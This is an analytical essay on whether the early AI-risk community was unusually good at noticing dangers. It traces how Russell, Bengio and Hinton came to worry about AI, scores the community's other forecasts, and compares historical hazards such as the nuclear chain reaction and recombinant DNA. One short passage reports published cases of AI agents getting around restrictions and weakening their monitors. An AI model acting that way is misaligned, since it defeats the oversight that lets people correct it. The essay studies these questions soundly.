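In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell recalls that the first edition of his textbook, from the mid-1990s, had a section called "What if we do succeed?" He included it because people in AI "weren't really thinking about that very much", probably because success was too far away. The book came out when Yudkowsky was about 15, several years before the Singularity Institute opened. Readers can check the section in the book itself.

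Russell began to speak out about the question in 2013, almost twenty years after he asked it. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people signed it. By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for a share of the money Musk had given for such work.

Quanta Magazine attributes Russell's new urgency to the speed of recent progress. He was particularly struck by a program that had learned within hours to play Atari video games better than people, starting with only the screen image and the goal of raising the score. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," he said.

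He also credited arguments, saying that over the previous few years "the community" had refined its account of why there might be a problem. The version he found most convincing was that people might build a machine that is extremely good at pursuing a goal, and then give it a goal that isn't quite right. He used Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips after someone asks it for some. So by 2015, Russell was drawing on the early community's work. It is harder to establish whether that work also prompted him to speak in 2013.

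Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook, yet David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who was a student at the time, recalls that many of his colleagues wrote him off as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", meaning the methods that neural networks were replacing. So people could ignore a messenger for belonging to an older branch of the field, even if he was not socially odd.

Russell's explanation for these reactions, in Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, is that people who are told their life's work could be incredibly harmful will come up with all kinds of reasons not to pay attention. He thinks the poor quality of the reasons is evidence of this. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't destroyed the world. Another was that a black hole might also appear near the Earth, and nobody worries about that. Russell answered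 that, with AI, it is as if many of the world's cleverest people were trying to make the black hole appear, and anyone would want to ask them why. He even met AI researchers who defended their field by claiming that human-level AI was impossible.

He may be right, but he is guessing at the motives of people who disagreed with him. People can also make bad arguments because they have barely thought about a question and would rather talk about something else, which is roughly what Karnofsky found when he looked for the experts' counterargument.

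### Bengio and his student

Yoshua Bengio has given the most detailed account of how an AI researcher changed his mind about AI risk. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio says he read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* in 2019. He understood the argument that machines might pursue goals people hadn't intended and thought it deserved some attention.

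He then carried on as before. He believed that human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, that society would benefit greatly long before then, and that it was hard to design safety measures for systems nobody could yet describe. The systems in his own laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He was glad that other people were studying AI safety.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected. GPT-4 then showed clear progress at reasoning, which he had considered the missing piece, and as far as he could tell, its makers had mostly used more computing power and more or better data. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling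 for a pause. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio put it more briefly in an interview for Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. He had learned from Russell's book that the problem was difficult and from ChatGPT that there might not be much time, so "one plus one equals two". Reading the book in 2019 hadn't been enough to change what he did, and someone who had never come across the argument could have seen ChatGPT as just a very impressive product.

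Bengio also describes an emotional obstacle. He had built his career and identity around doing good for humanity, and it was painful to think that he might have been contributing to something destructive. He says people in that position tend to brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments, and that he had been "looking the other way" himself.

Bengio tells the story slightly differently in the interview, where he says he first encountered the idea about a decade earlier, so around 2013, and that he supervised Krueger's master's degree although he "didn't really pay too much attention" to his student's concerns. In the essay, the story begins with Russell's book, and Krueger appears only in the acknowledgements. The accounts are compatible, but the essay describes only one book and one chatbot from those ten years of half-listening. Krueger remembers a further stage, in which Bengio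 moved fairly quickly from treating the worry as nonsense to calling it valid but less pressing than other problems.

Krueger remembers that people had little interest in discussing the subject. In the early years, some researchers openly mocked it. By about 2016, the year of the first safety workshop at a major machine-learning conference, most had become polite, which he found almost stranger. He would tell someone at a conference that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, and they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. He felt as if they thought he was in a cult and were kindly changing the subject.

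Krueger's account agrees with the surveys, though he wrote it about ten years later, after events had made him look far-sighted, and the conversations people remember that long are usually the odd ones. In the interview, Bengio guessed with a laugh that only about 0.1% of machine-learning researchers used to pay attention to existential risk, rising to perhaps 5% by 2023. Yet in 2016 the median researcher already put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. If Bengio's guess about the earlier period and the 2016 estimate are even roughly right, many researchers believed there was some danger but hardly any paid attention to it.

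### Hinton changes his mind

Krueger recalls that Hinton, too, played down the risk in the mid-2010s. Hinton had heard about it. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom describes a 2015 conversation between them in which Hinton was gloomy about how governments would use AI. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, and Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

In the spring of 2023 Hinton began to warn in public that AI could drive humanity extinct. Bengio summarises the argument from Hinton's talk in Cambridge that May. A machine that used only the same principles of learning as a brain would still have an advantage, because digital computers calculate exactly and can pass what they have learned directly to one another. People have to explain things, and speech carries only about 39 bits per second. Thousands of copies of a program could each learn something different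 and share it almost at once, so such a machine would soon know far more than any of us.

This argument comes from comparing brains with computers, which Hinton had been doing for most of his life, and it doesn't require any transhumanist beliefs or a calculation about future generations. He could have made much of the argument decades earlier, since the speed of digital communication was already known. What seems to have changed is his opinion of how well digital learning worked.

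### Evidence, incentives and stigma

The reasons these researchers gave, or that others gave on their behalf, concern evidence, incentives and stigma. An odd outsider is freer from some of these than from others.

Everyone had the same evidence. AI systems in 2000 and 2009 were weak, and people without academic careers could see this as well as professors could. Experts had good reason to connect the danger with the pace of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the risk of a deadly AI-related catastrophe about five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. The early community differed in thinking that a distant danger might still deserve work now. A person doesn't need an unusual personality to reach that conclusion, since it can come from expected-value reasoning or from supposing that the problem will take a long time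 to solve.

Experience may also have misled the insiders. People who had spent thirty years working with robots that couldn't see had learned to distrust exciting predictions. Outsiders hadn't had these disappointments, so they were freer to imagine success, but also to imagine it coming much too soon.

An outsider can escape incentives more easily, because someone who has never built an AI system has no life's work to defend. But this applies to nearly everyone, so it can't be a special advantage of contrarian or autistic people. It also doesn't fit Yudkowsky especially well. When he realised that a superintelligence might kill everyone, building one was his life's plan, and he was being paid to pursue it. After he changed his mind, his incentives reversed, since an institute that exists to reduce a danger has some interest in the danger being real.

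Financial incentives alone also don't easily explain the recent warnings. Field found academics more sceptical than people in AI companies, who have more money at stake. Company staff may know more about the newest systems, or people who take powerful AI seriously may be more likely to join such companies. Describing a product as dangerously powerful could also help advertise it, but asking governments for the means to slow it down would be an odd way to promote it.

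The strongest case that temperament mattered is that it could help people withstand stigma. Selman's colleagues associated the warnings with alarmists, and the machine-learning researchers Karnofsky met were afraid of looking unserious. People who don't notice ridicule, or whose friends find the same ideas reasonable, find it easier to work on them. On the Extropians' list, there was hardly any stigma attached to doing so.

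But stigma may not have been the main obstacle. By Krueger's account, mockery had largely given way to politeness by 2016, yet most researchers still were not interested. The large change in attention came after 2022, with systems that anyone could try. The community's oddness may therefore better explain how a few people could keep going between about 2000 and 2015 than why everyone else stayed away.

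### How separate were these routes?

If established researchers had all become concerned about AI existential risk on their own, the early community would look much less important. The table shows what those researchers had in common with the community.

| Researcher | Met the idea | Spoke out | What seems to have moved them | Link to the early community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | By the mid-1990s | 2013 | Faster progress and better arguments | Using Bostrom's arguments by 2015 |
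| Selman | By 2008–09 | About 2014 | Machines that could see and hear | Outside warnings that he first thought alarmist |
| Bengio | About 2013 | 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4, on top of Russell's book | Indirect, through Russell and the pause letter |
| Hinton | By 2015 | 2023 | The advantages of digital learning | Had talked with Bostrom |

Russell comes closest to having discovered the problem independently. As far as anyone can tell, he raised the question in print on his own initiative, and he was a successful insider with none of the social disadvantages central to the composition claim. His case shows that someone with an ordinary academic career could conceive of the problem, but he might not have begun campaigning in 2013 without the early community, whose arguments he was soon using.

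It is harder to tell whether Krueger first got the idea of AI risk from the community. He now posts on LessWrong, but so do many people who came to AI risk by another route. If he did get the idea from the community, its arguments had reached Bengio's laboratory by about 2013 and made almost no impression there.

The recent warnings are even less independent, so it would be a mistake to count them all as conclusions that experts reached separately. In September 2026, Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano, an early effective altruist, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Krueger is one of Field's co-authors, and some of the companies whose employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* have hired people from the effective altruism movement for years.

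Bengio and Hinton both changed their positions within the same few months of 2023, after language models had improved, rather than around 2014 and 2015, when the early community made its case most forcefully. They would probably have been just as surprised by ChatGPT if LessWrong had never existed. But when Bengio then looked for an explanation of how to control such a system, he found people who had been working on the question for twenty years and could tell him it was still unsolved.

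## The community's record on other predictions

If the early community's unusual make-up gave it a general ability to notice neglected dangers, its members should have been right about other things too. They often wrote down what they expected and when, so there are many predictions to check. Many of those from the 1990s were wrong.

Tabarrok, who read through the Extropians' old messages, also reviewed forecasts that seven of them made in 1995. The seven included Drexler and Nick Szabo, one of the likely inventors of Bitcoin. They estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-replicating machines would be consuming asteroids. Neither had happened by 2026. Matthews had this record in mind when he wrote of futurism "going badly wrong".

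These forecasts were mostly about things people hoped for, and people might be naive about their hopes but alert to danger. However, someone who fears a technology still has to judge whether anyone can build it and how soon, just as someone who welcomes it does.

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build objects atom by atom, clear blocked capillaries and scrub pollutants from the air. By 1999, according to Yudkowsky, Drexler was estimating that this molecular nanotechnology would arrive around 2013, and Yudkowsky himself guessed 2010 at the latest. No such machine exists in 2026.

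Official bodies were much more skeptical of the idea, and a Royal Society report dismissed it. So far the Royal Society has been a better guide than the Extropians. A commenter on Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) complains that such reports aim to look respectable rather than to be accurate. The commenter may be right, but anyone who had learned from AI to trust the odd outsiders over the institutions would have judged this idea badly.

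Cryonics is harder to score. It means preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* lists it among the technologies the movement advocated. Max More ran the leading cryonics organisation for a decade, and Hal Finney, another prominent Extropian, has been preserved there since 2014. Nobody has revived a cryonics patient, but supporters' case never depended on revival happening this soon, and many would say that a small chance of revival is better than none. We may never learn whether they were right, so their support for cryonics shows that they were willing to act on long odds, but not that they were good at judging them.

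More defends the movement's record in his comment on Roots of Progress, pointing out that Finney and several other Extropians created Bitcoin. That is a success, but building something you predicted shows a different talent from foreseeing a danger.

Hope may have distorted some of the predicted dates. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks on a talk that Pattie Maes, his former postdoctoral student, gave in 1993. Maes had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that people would download their minds into computers, and plotted their predicted dates against the years they would turn seventy. The two matched for each person. But Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found no sign that forecasters tended to place its arrival near the end of their own lives. It did find that the experts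 contradicted one another, and that the most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made.

Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute and Sotala at MIRI, so the community was publishing evidence against its own favourite kind of forecast.

### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Yudkowsky's predictions deserve separate treatment because he did so much to sustain concern about AI. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel lists predictions by Yudkowsky that he considers dramatic and overconfident. Garfinkel thinks misaligned AI may deserve more attention than any other existential risk, but he worries that newcomers are frightening themselves by deferring to one very confident man.

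The two clearest misses are the nanotechnology forecast and the prediction that the Singularity Institute's own AI would surpass humans around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also quotes documentation in which the Institute promised that Flare, a programming language it later abandoned, would solve problems that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language". As late as 2005, Yudkowsky thought a theory he was working on might let a very small team of brilliant people build a general AI.

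Garfinkel's third example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky's typical scenario was "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team would have a few deep insights and write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. An intelligence explosion would follow. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that once the AI had nanotechnology, the world's output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of a hundred billion billion) in not much more than a week.

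Yudkowsky reasoned that the design of a brain can't be very long, because the human genome fits in less than a gigabyte. He also noted that humans do science and chimpanzees do none, although their brains have mostly the same architecture, which suggested to him that a small improvement in design can make an enormous difference. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", roughly what we would now call data. Garfinkel finds that Hanson's side fits the following decade better, though Hanson wasn't imagining today's AI either.

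This sample is deliberately unfair, since Garfinkel says that he picked misses and that a full review would look better. He also gave about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something in the post. He later wrote that he should have either dropped his claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly. Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast, although Garfinkel doesn't think 20 is all that young.

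A person can also be good at finding important ideas and bad at putting probabilities on them. When hardly anyone was looking at a question, as with AI risk in 2001, the first skill may matter more. The composition claim is about noticing, so it can be true even if the community was quite overconfident. But overconfidence is still a problem, because a group that is equally sure about nanotechnology and AI gives outsiders no way to tell which warning to act on.

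### Neural networks

The basement scenario also reflected a misjudgement about how people would build powerful AI. Today's systems are large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data using vast numbers of chips. Yudkowsky had long doubted that this approach would get so far. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that GPT-4 had gone beyond where he had expected the approach to lead, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

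People on LessWrong still argue about what he got wrong. His critics say that he and his admirers, as a group, dismissed neural networks and built much of their thinking about safety on that mistake. His defenders say he always accepted that neural networks might work one day, and expected them to be dangerous because nobody would understand them. The interview suggests that he badly underestimated how far neural networks would go, but did not think them impossible.

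The community as a whole did not share this error. The rationalist essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2020 that making networks bigger might be most of what was needed, and some effective altruists, including Dario Amodei, were by then training large ones. They had followed the research closely. Temperament doesn't easily explain their success, since Yudkowsky was at least as contrarian. Legg had warned him in 2008 about working on friendliness without a concrete AI design, and that warning now looks sound.

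### COVID-19

Rationalists often cite the first weeks of the pandemic as a success for their community. This is a fairer comparison than nanotechnology, because the danger was real and many institutions were slow to respond.

At the end of February 2020 the rationalist blogger Jacob Falkovich published the essay *Seeing the Smoke*. He compared the public to subjects in an experiment who stayed in a room filling with smoke because nobody else was reacting. He urged readers to start preparing for the coronavirus instead of waiting for permission to worry. LessWrong opened a thread for practical advice at about the same time. Many Americans were not yet taking the virus seriously. On 26 February President Trump said that the country's 15 cases would soon be close to zero, and on the 29th the Surgeon General told people to stop buying masks.

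Specialists had warned about the virus earlier, though. Taiwan began inspecting passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. On 17 January epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated that the city had had about 1,700 cases, when the official count was 41. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. In mid-February the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch warned that a pandemic might infect 40% to 70% of the world's adults. And on 25 February, just before Falkovich's essay came out, Nancy Messonnier of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States and might severely disrupt daily life.

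So these rationalists were ahead of most of the public and many politicians, but behind the epidemiologists who were paying attention. Their strength was believing the specialists and acting on what they said while others hesitated, which is closer to the second step of noticing than the first.

Alexander made a similar argument that April. He noted that on 20 February a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had given only a 3% chance of 200,000 cases within a month, and there were more than that. He blamed people for treating "we can't be sure" as a reason to do nothing, rather than for failing to predict the pandemic, because even a 10% chance of disaster would have justified some modest precautions. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, and it led to good advice in this case.

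Businesses could have reasoned the same way, but Matthews notes that they were unprepared. American share prices reached a record on 19 February, almost three weeks after the World Health Organization declared an emergency, then fell by more than a tenth in the last week of the month.

The specific advice was less impressive. One popular suggestion on LessWrong was to put copper tape on surfaces that people often touch, because viruses don't survive long on copper, but the virus turned out to spread mainly through the air. The bloggers did better on masks. Alexander reviewed the evidence on 23 March and thought masks probably helped, eleven days before the CDC began to recommend cloth masks to the public.

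People also tend to share the posts that turned out to be right, and nobody seems to have counted the reassuring ones. Besides, effective altruists had been funding work on pandemics for years, so they had more reason than most to watch the news from Wuhan, whatever their personalities.

### FTX

The community failed to foresee the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among the best-known effective altruists and one of the movement's largest donors. That February he had started the Future Fund, which aimed to give away at least $100 million within a year, largely to protect the long-term future. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX went bankrupt the next day with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

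The economist Tyler Cowen remarked at the time that hardly anyone at the fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, though they were as close to it as anyone could be. He concluded that we should doubt their ability to foresee far more complex and distant dangers.

The argument is weaker than it sounds. Professional investors missed the fraud too, and the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote off more than $200 million. Spotting a fraud requires looking at accounts and distrusting someone you like, which is very different from thinking about machines that don't exist yet. But if foresight depends that much on the subject, the community's success with AI can't show that it is good at noticing danger in general.

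Some members did have suspicions about Bankman-Fried. A group of effective altruists left his trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2018 because of how he ran it, and Time magazine reported in 2023 that several leaders of the movement had heard warnings about him. The members who noticed a problem believed it mattered but could not persuade the people who most needed to hear it, and the community had had the same difficulty with AI.

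### Two verdicts on futurists

The community's record is more informative when compared with the typical record of other groups that made bold predictions, but reviewers disagree about how accurate futurists usually are.

Karnofsky commissioned the firm Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-20th century. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining people, so their fame shouldn't depend on having been right. Arb went through 475 files of their essays, books and interviews, left out the fiction, and graded each prediction for difficulty as well as accuracy. Asimov got about half right, including some hard ones, such as his 1964 prediction that people would use the screen of a phone to read documents and books. Clarke had a similar score on easier predictions, and Heinlein got about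 35% right.

Karnofsky calls the writers' record "fine", though he admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good score. They were guessing casually about events decades away, and he thinks that together they did about as well as you might expect of reasonably thoughtful people, though Heinlein may have been guessing blindly. People who forecast advanced AI put in much more work, and he argues that we should take them seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov.

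Luu, a software engineer, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. He began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and every one he looked at had a poor record. He put Patrick Dixon's accuracy at 10%, Ray Kurzweil's at 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku's at 3%. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had put Kurzweil's at 86%, citing the same list that Luu checked.

A gap between 7% and 86% must come mostly from differences between the graders. Many of these predictions are so vague that people can disagree about whether they came true. For example, Heinlein's claim that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft was originally marked correct. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay thought it should be a plain miss, and the man who had collected the data agreed to change it to ambiguous.

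A forecaster's accuracy also depends on how bold the predictions are. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100% for accuracy, mostly for betting against other people's wild predictions. This method is sensible, but nobody who used it in 2000 would have predicted superhuman AI.

Kurzweil is the closest of these futurists to the early community. Volunteers graded predictions he made in 1999 and found that those for 2009 were about half right and half wrong. According to *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), more than half of those for 2019 were strongly wrong. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that the errors were mainly in hardware and biology, while the predictions about software held up much better. Several, such as the one about translation apps that people can use in ordinary conversation, came true only years after he expected.

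That pattern may be common. The LessWrong post *Futurism's Track Record* gives an impression, based on reading many old predictions, that futurists have judged what is technically possible much better than educated opinion has, but expected it too soon and had little idea how it would affect society. If this is right, we should have believed the early community when it said that superhuman machines were possible, and doubted its dates. Its warning that such machines would be dangerous is partly a claim about how a technology will affect society, which is what futurists are worst at predicting.

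Luu and Karnofsky agree more than their headlines suggest. Luu found that the worst forecasters applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything and never seriously examined their past mistakes. The better ones knew their subject deeply and learned from their errors. He picked these better forecasters from memory, and admits this could bias the comparison. Karnofsky likewise expects people to do better when they put in more work. Neither attributes the good forecasters' success to their being unusual or similar to one another.

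### Recent forecasts about AI

The community's successors have done much better on AI. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both came out of the effective altruist and AI-risk world, made predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025. Matthews calls these "very, very accurate", though he gives no scores. He says their main mistake was to expect AI companies to earn much less than they did.

Matthews does give figures for Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 report *Situational Awareness* surprised readers with how fast it expected AI to grow. Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews says the actual total is on track to reach $650–700 billion, so even this forecast was 20% to 26% below the likely result.

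Aschenbrenner, who foresaw hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, was also among the Future Fund staff who resigned when FTX collapsed. He had not foreseen that the fund was about to run out of money.

Cotra, Wildeford and Aschenbrenner had all spent years studying AI, so their knowledge could explain the results at least as well as their temperament. They were also forecasting only a year or two ahead, from trends already visible. In 1996 no such trend existed. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) described forecasts of when AI would arrive as "all over the map", with no visible difference between experts and everyone else.

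The older predictions that AI would become enormously capable have largely come true. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Some forecasts that once sounded wild may turn out too cautious. For example, in a 1995 interview recorded in Elon University's collection of predictions, Moravec expected robots to be as clever as people by 2040.

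Some evidence also supports the warnings about control. AI companies have published cases in which their agents got around restrictions to finish a task, or weakened the systems that were supposed to monitor them. Clemmensen had argued on the Extropians' list that a machine could do harm as a side effect, without malice, and these cases look a little like a small version of that.

But people noticed these incidents and could still correct the systems involved. Nobody has yet seen whether a much more capable AI would permanently escape human control, or whether it would then kill everyone. If it did, no one would be alive to confirm that the forecast was right. The incidents give some early support to the idea that AI could pose a serious control problem, but they don't test the forecast of catastrophe.

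### How impressive is one success?

Even a spectacularly successful prediction can be luck if enough people are guessing. Locus Online makes this point about science fiction, which has produced thousands of predictions, enough that a few were bound to come true.

Suppose 20 contrarian groups each raise 10 alarms, and each alarm independently has a 1% chance of proving right by luck. The chance that all 200 alarms fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one group gets something right is about 87%. People would then look for what was special about that group, even though its success was due to luck.

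A group picked out in advance would have only about a 10% chance of at least one lucky success, so it matters whether anyone singled out the early community before AI took off. Matthews singled it out before then, but only to criticize it.

A group's false alarms matter too. Suppose one group in 20 is good at noticing dangers, and each of its alarms has a 10% chance of proving right, compared with 1% for other groups. Before seeing a group's record, we should give it a 5% chance of being good at noticing dangers. The table shows what that chance should be after we see the record.

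| Alarms raised | Proved right | Chance that the group is good at this |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 32% |
| 10 | 1 | 18% |
| 20 | 1 | 8% |
| 10 | 2 | 71% |

It matters how we count the community's alarms. In this invented example, one success in 20 alarms barely changes the starting figure, while two successes in ten change it enormously. One success looks fairly impressive if we include only the dangers that members considered most urgent, such as nanotechnology, engineered pandemics and AI, because that list is short. It looks much less impressive if we add every confident forecast about lifespans, asteroids and programming languages.

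COVID-19 is the best candidate for a second success, but the community did not find this danger by itself. The accurate forecasts about AI in 2025 and 2026 don't count as separate successes either, because the first success was also about AI.

A group's reasons matter as well as its results, because a group that understood what it was predicting should have got some of the details right beforehand. Suppose a good group has a 50% chance of being right about the reasons for its success, and a lucky group only 10%. For a group with one success in ten alarms, correct reasons would then raise the probability that it was good rather than lucky from 18% to 53%.

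The early community's reasons were partly correct. Its members expected machines to keep improving beyond the point that most experts considered, and some saw that a machine could cause trouble just by pursuing its task, so their concern was more than a lucky guess. But many also wrongly expected a small team to write the decisive program by hand on modest computers.

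## How other large hazards were first noticed

If noticing a neglected danger takes a community of misfits, misfits should also have been among the first to warn of other major dangers. Five well-documented hazards allow a rough check: the nuclear chain reaction, recombinant DNA, damage to the ozone layer, nuclear winter and global warming. In most of these cases established scientists raised the alarm, though several were working outside their usual subject.

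### Szilard, Fermi and 10%

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from the Nazis to England, fits the composition claim best. In 1933 he had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. If an atom hit by one neutron gave off two, each of those could hit another atom, and the reaction would multiply and release an enormous amount of energy. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that for over five years Szilard alone concentrated on this problem.

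Szilard patented his idea for a chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that many people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action". Britain's leading physicists thought the chain reaction wouldn't work, suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and believed secrecy was alien to science.

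They had a point about the physics. Szilard's patent relied partly on heavy kinds of neutron that nobody had found, and he knew of no element that would behave as he needed. On 21 December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw it. A few weeks later he learned that chemists in Germany had split uranium, and he cancelled the letter. The early community has studied this precedent. MIRI's *New report* (2015) concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

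By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, without a job. He asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that work on fission should stay secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he and Rabi went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him, he put the chance at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

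Szilard thought that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative. To Fermi, this meant playing down the possibility, while to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. People who worry about AI are fond of this story. Bengio uses it to argue that caution means different things when scientists decide what to believe and when people decide what to do. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, goes straight from Szilard's idea in 1933 to the conversation with Fermi, skipping the five years in which the sceptics were right about his designs.

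Like the AI researchers who later gave a 5% chance of extinction, Fermi named a sizeable probability, 10%, and carried on. But he could soon find out more. Szilard's wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was, so he borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy friend and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn saw in one afternoon that splitting uranium released neutrons. An experiment by Fermi confirmed it.

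Szilard's allies were mostly fellow refugees, including the Hungarians Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller and the Austrian Victor Weisskopf. They feared the Nazis and trusted one another, so they were an unusual community of a kind. But Fermi, who opposed them, was also a refugee, from Fascist Italy, so being a refugee does not fully explain who wanted precautions.

Being outsiders also made them less persuasive. They asked Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris to hold back its results, and the team refused. According to Weart, one reason was that the plan seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. He thinks the French might have found it more plausible coming from Fermi. The paper Joliot's team published helped start official research in Britain and Germany.

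The American government was also slow. Fermi briefed a Navy committee that spring, and afterwards one of the Navy's advisers phoned a physicist to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist. Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt in August, and a uranium committee met in October but did little. Effective secrecy began only in the summer of 1940, when Gregory Breit, a physicist on a National Research Council committee, wrote to the editors of scientific journals and got them to send him papers on fission before publishing them. Szilard had wanted something like this for five years, but arranging it took someone with an official position.

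### Biologists halt their own experiments

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different species. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined other DNA to DNA from a virus that can cause tumours. Before Berg published the work in 1972, his colleague Robert Pollack warned him that such molecules might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put them into bacteria, but he paused because he could not be certain his staff were safe. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, gives a large role to experiments by two of Berg's graduate students, Janet Mertz and John Morrow, which caused fear and excitement.

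In 1973 other researchers put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and several scientists asked the National Academy of Sciences to act. In July 1974, Berg and a group that included James Watson published a letter asking everyone to stop the riskiest experiments. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, and agreed that the research could resume under strict rules.

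The National Institutes of Health issued the rules in July 1976, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The most dangerous work required airlocks and a shower on the way out, and some experiments had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The Institutes paid for most of this research, so they could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules.

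Nobody had fallen ill when biologists raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, and Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, admits that they had few data. He now thinks the people who saw no risk were right, because hundreds of millions of experiments have caused no documented harm to public health. False alarms therefore don't come only from odd outsiders, since some of the best-placed scientists in the field seem to have raised one. Berg doesn't regret it, and he believes the public trusted the biologists because they chose to stop when they had every incentive to continue their experiments.

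Horvitz and Selman played down the likeness between the biologists' meeting and their own AI panel's 2009 meeting on the grounds that the biologists had urgently needed to deal with a new power to alter genes, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress". Selman later added that the DNA experiments had posed an immediate risk to researchers and the public, which physical containment had largely dealt with. He thought AI researchers could agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder because self-driving cars and trading systems need it too.

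These contrasts help explain why the biologists acted and the AI researchers didn't. A biologist in 1974 could picture a particular bacterium escaping from a particular laboratory, perhaps her own, while AI researchers in 2009 had no machine that needed containing.

### Two chemists and the ozone layer

In 1971 James Lovelock took his invention, an extremely sensitive gas detector, on a voyage from England to Antarctica. Every air sample contained a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), an industrial gas with no known natural source. The atmosphere held roughly as much of it as manufacturers had ever made.

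Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, wondered what would eventually happen to a chlorofluorocarbon that had been detected in the atmosphere. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalls adding the question to his yearly proposal to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had funded his work on radioactive tracers since 1956. The Commission agreed, provided he took some of the money from his existing research. Mario Molina, who had just joined the group, chose the problem from several he was offered. Neither man had significant experience in atmospheric chemistry.

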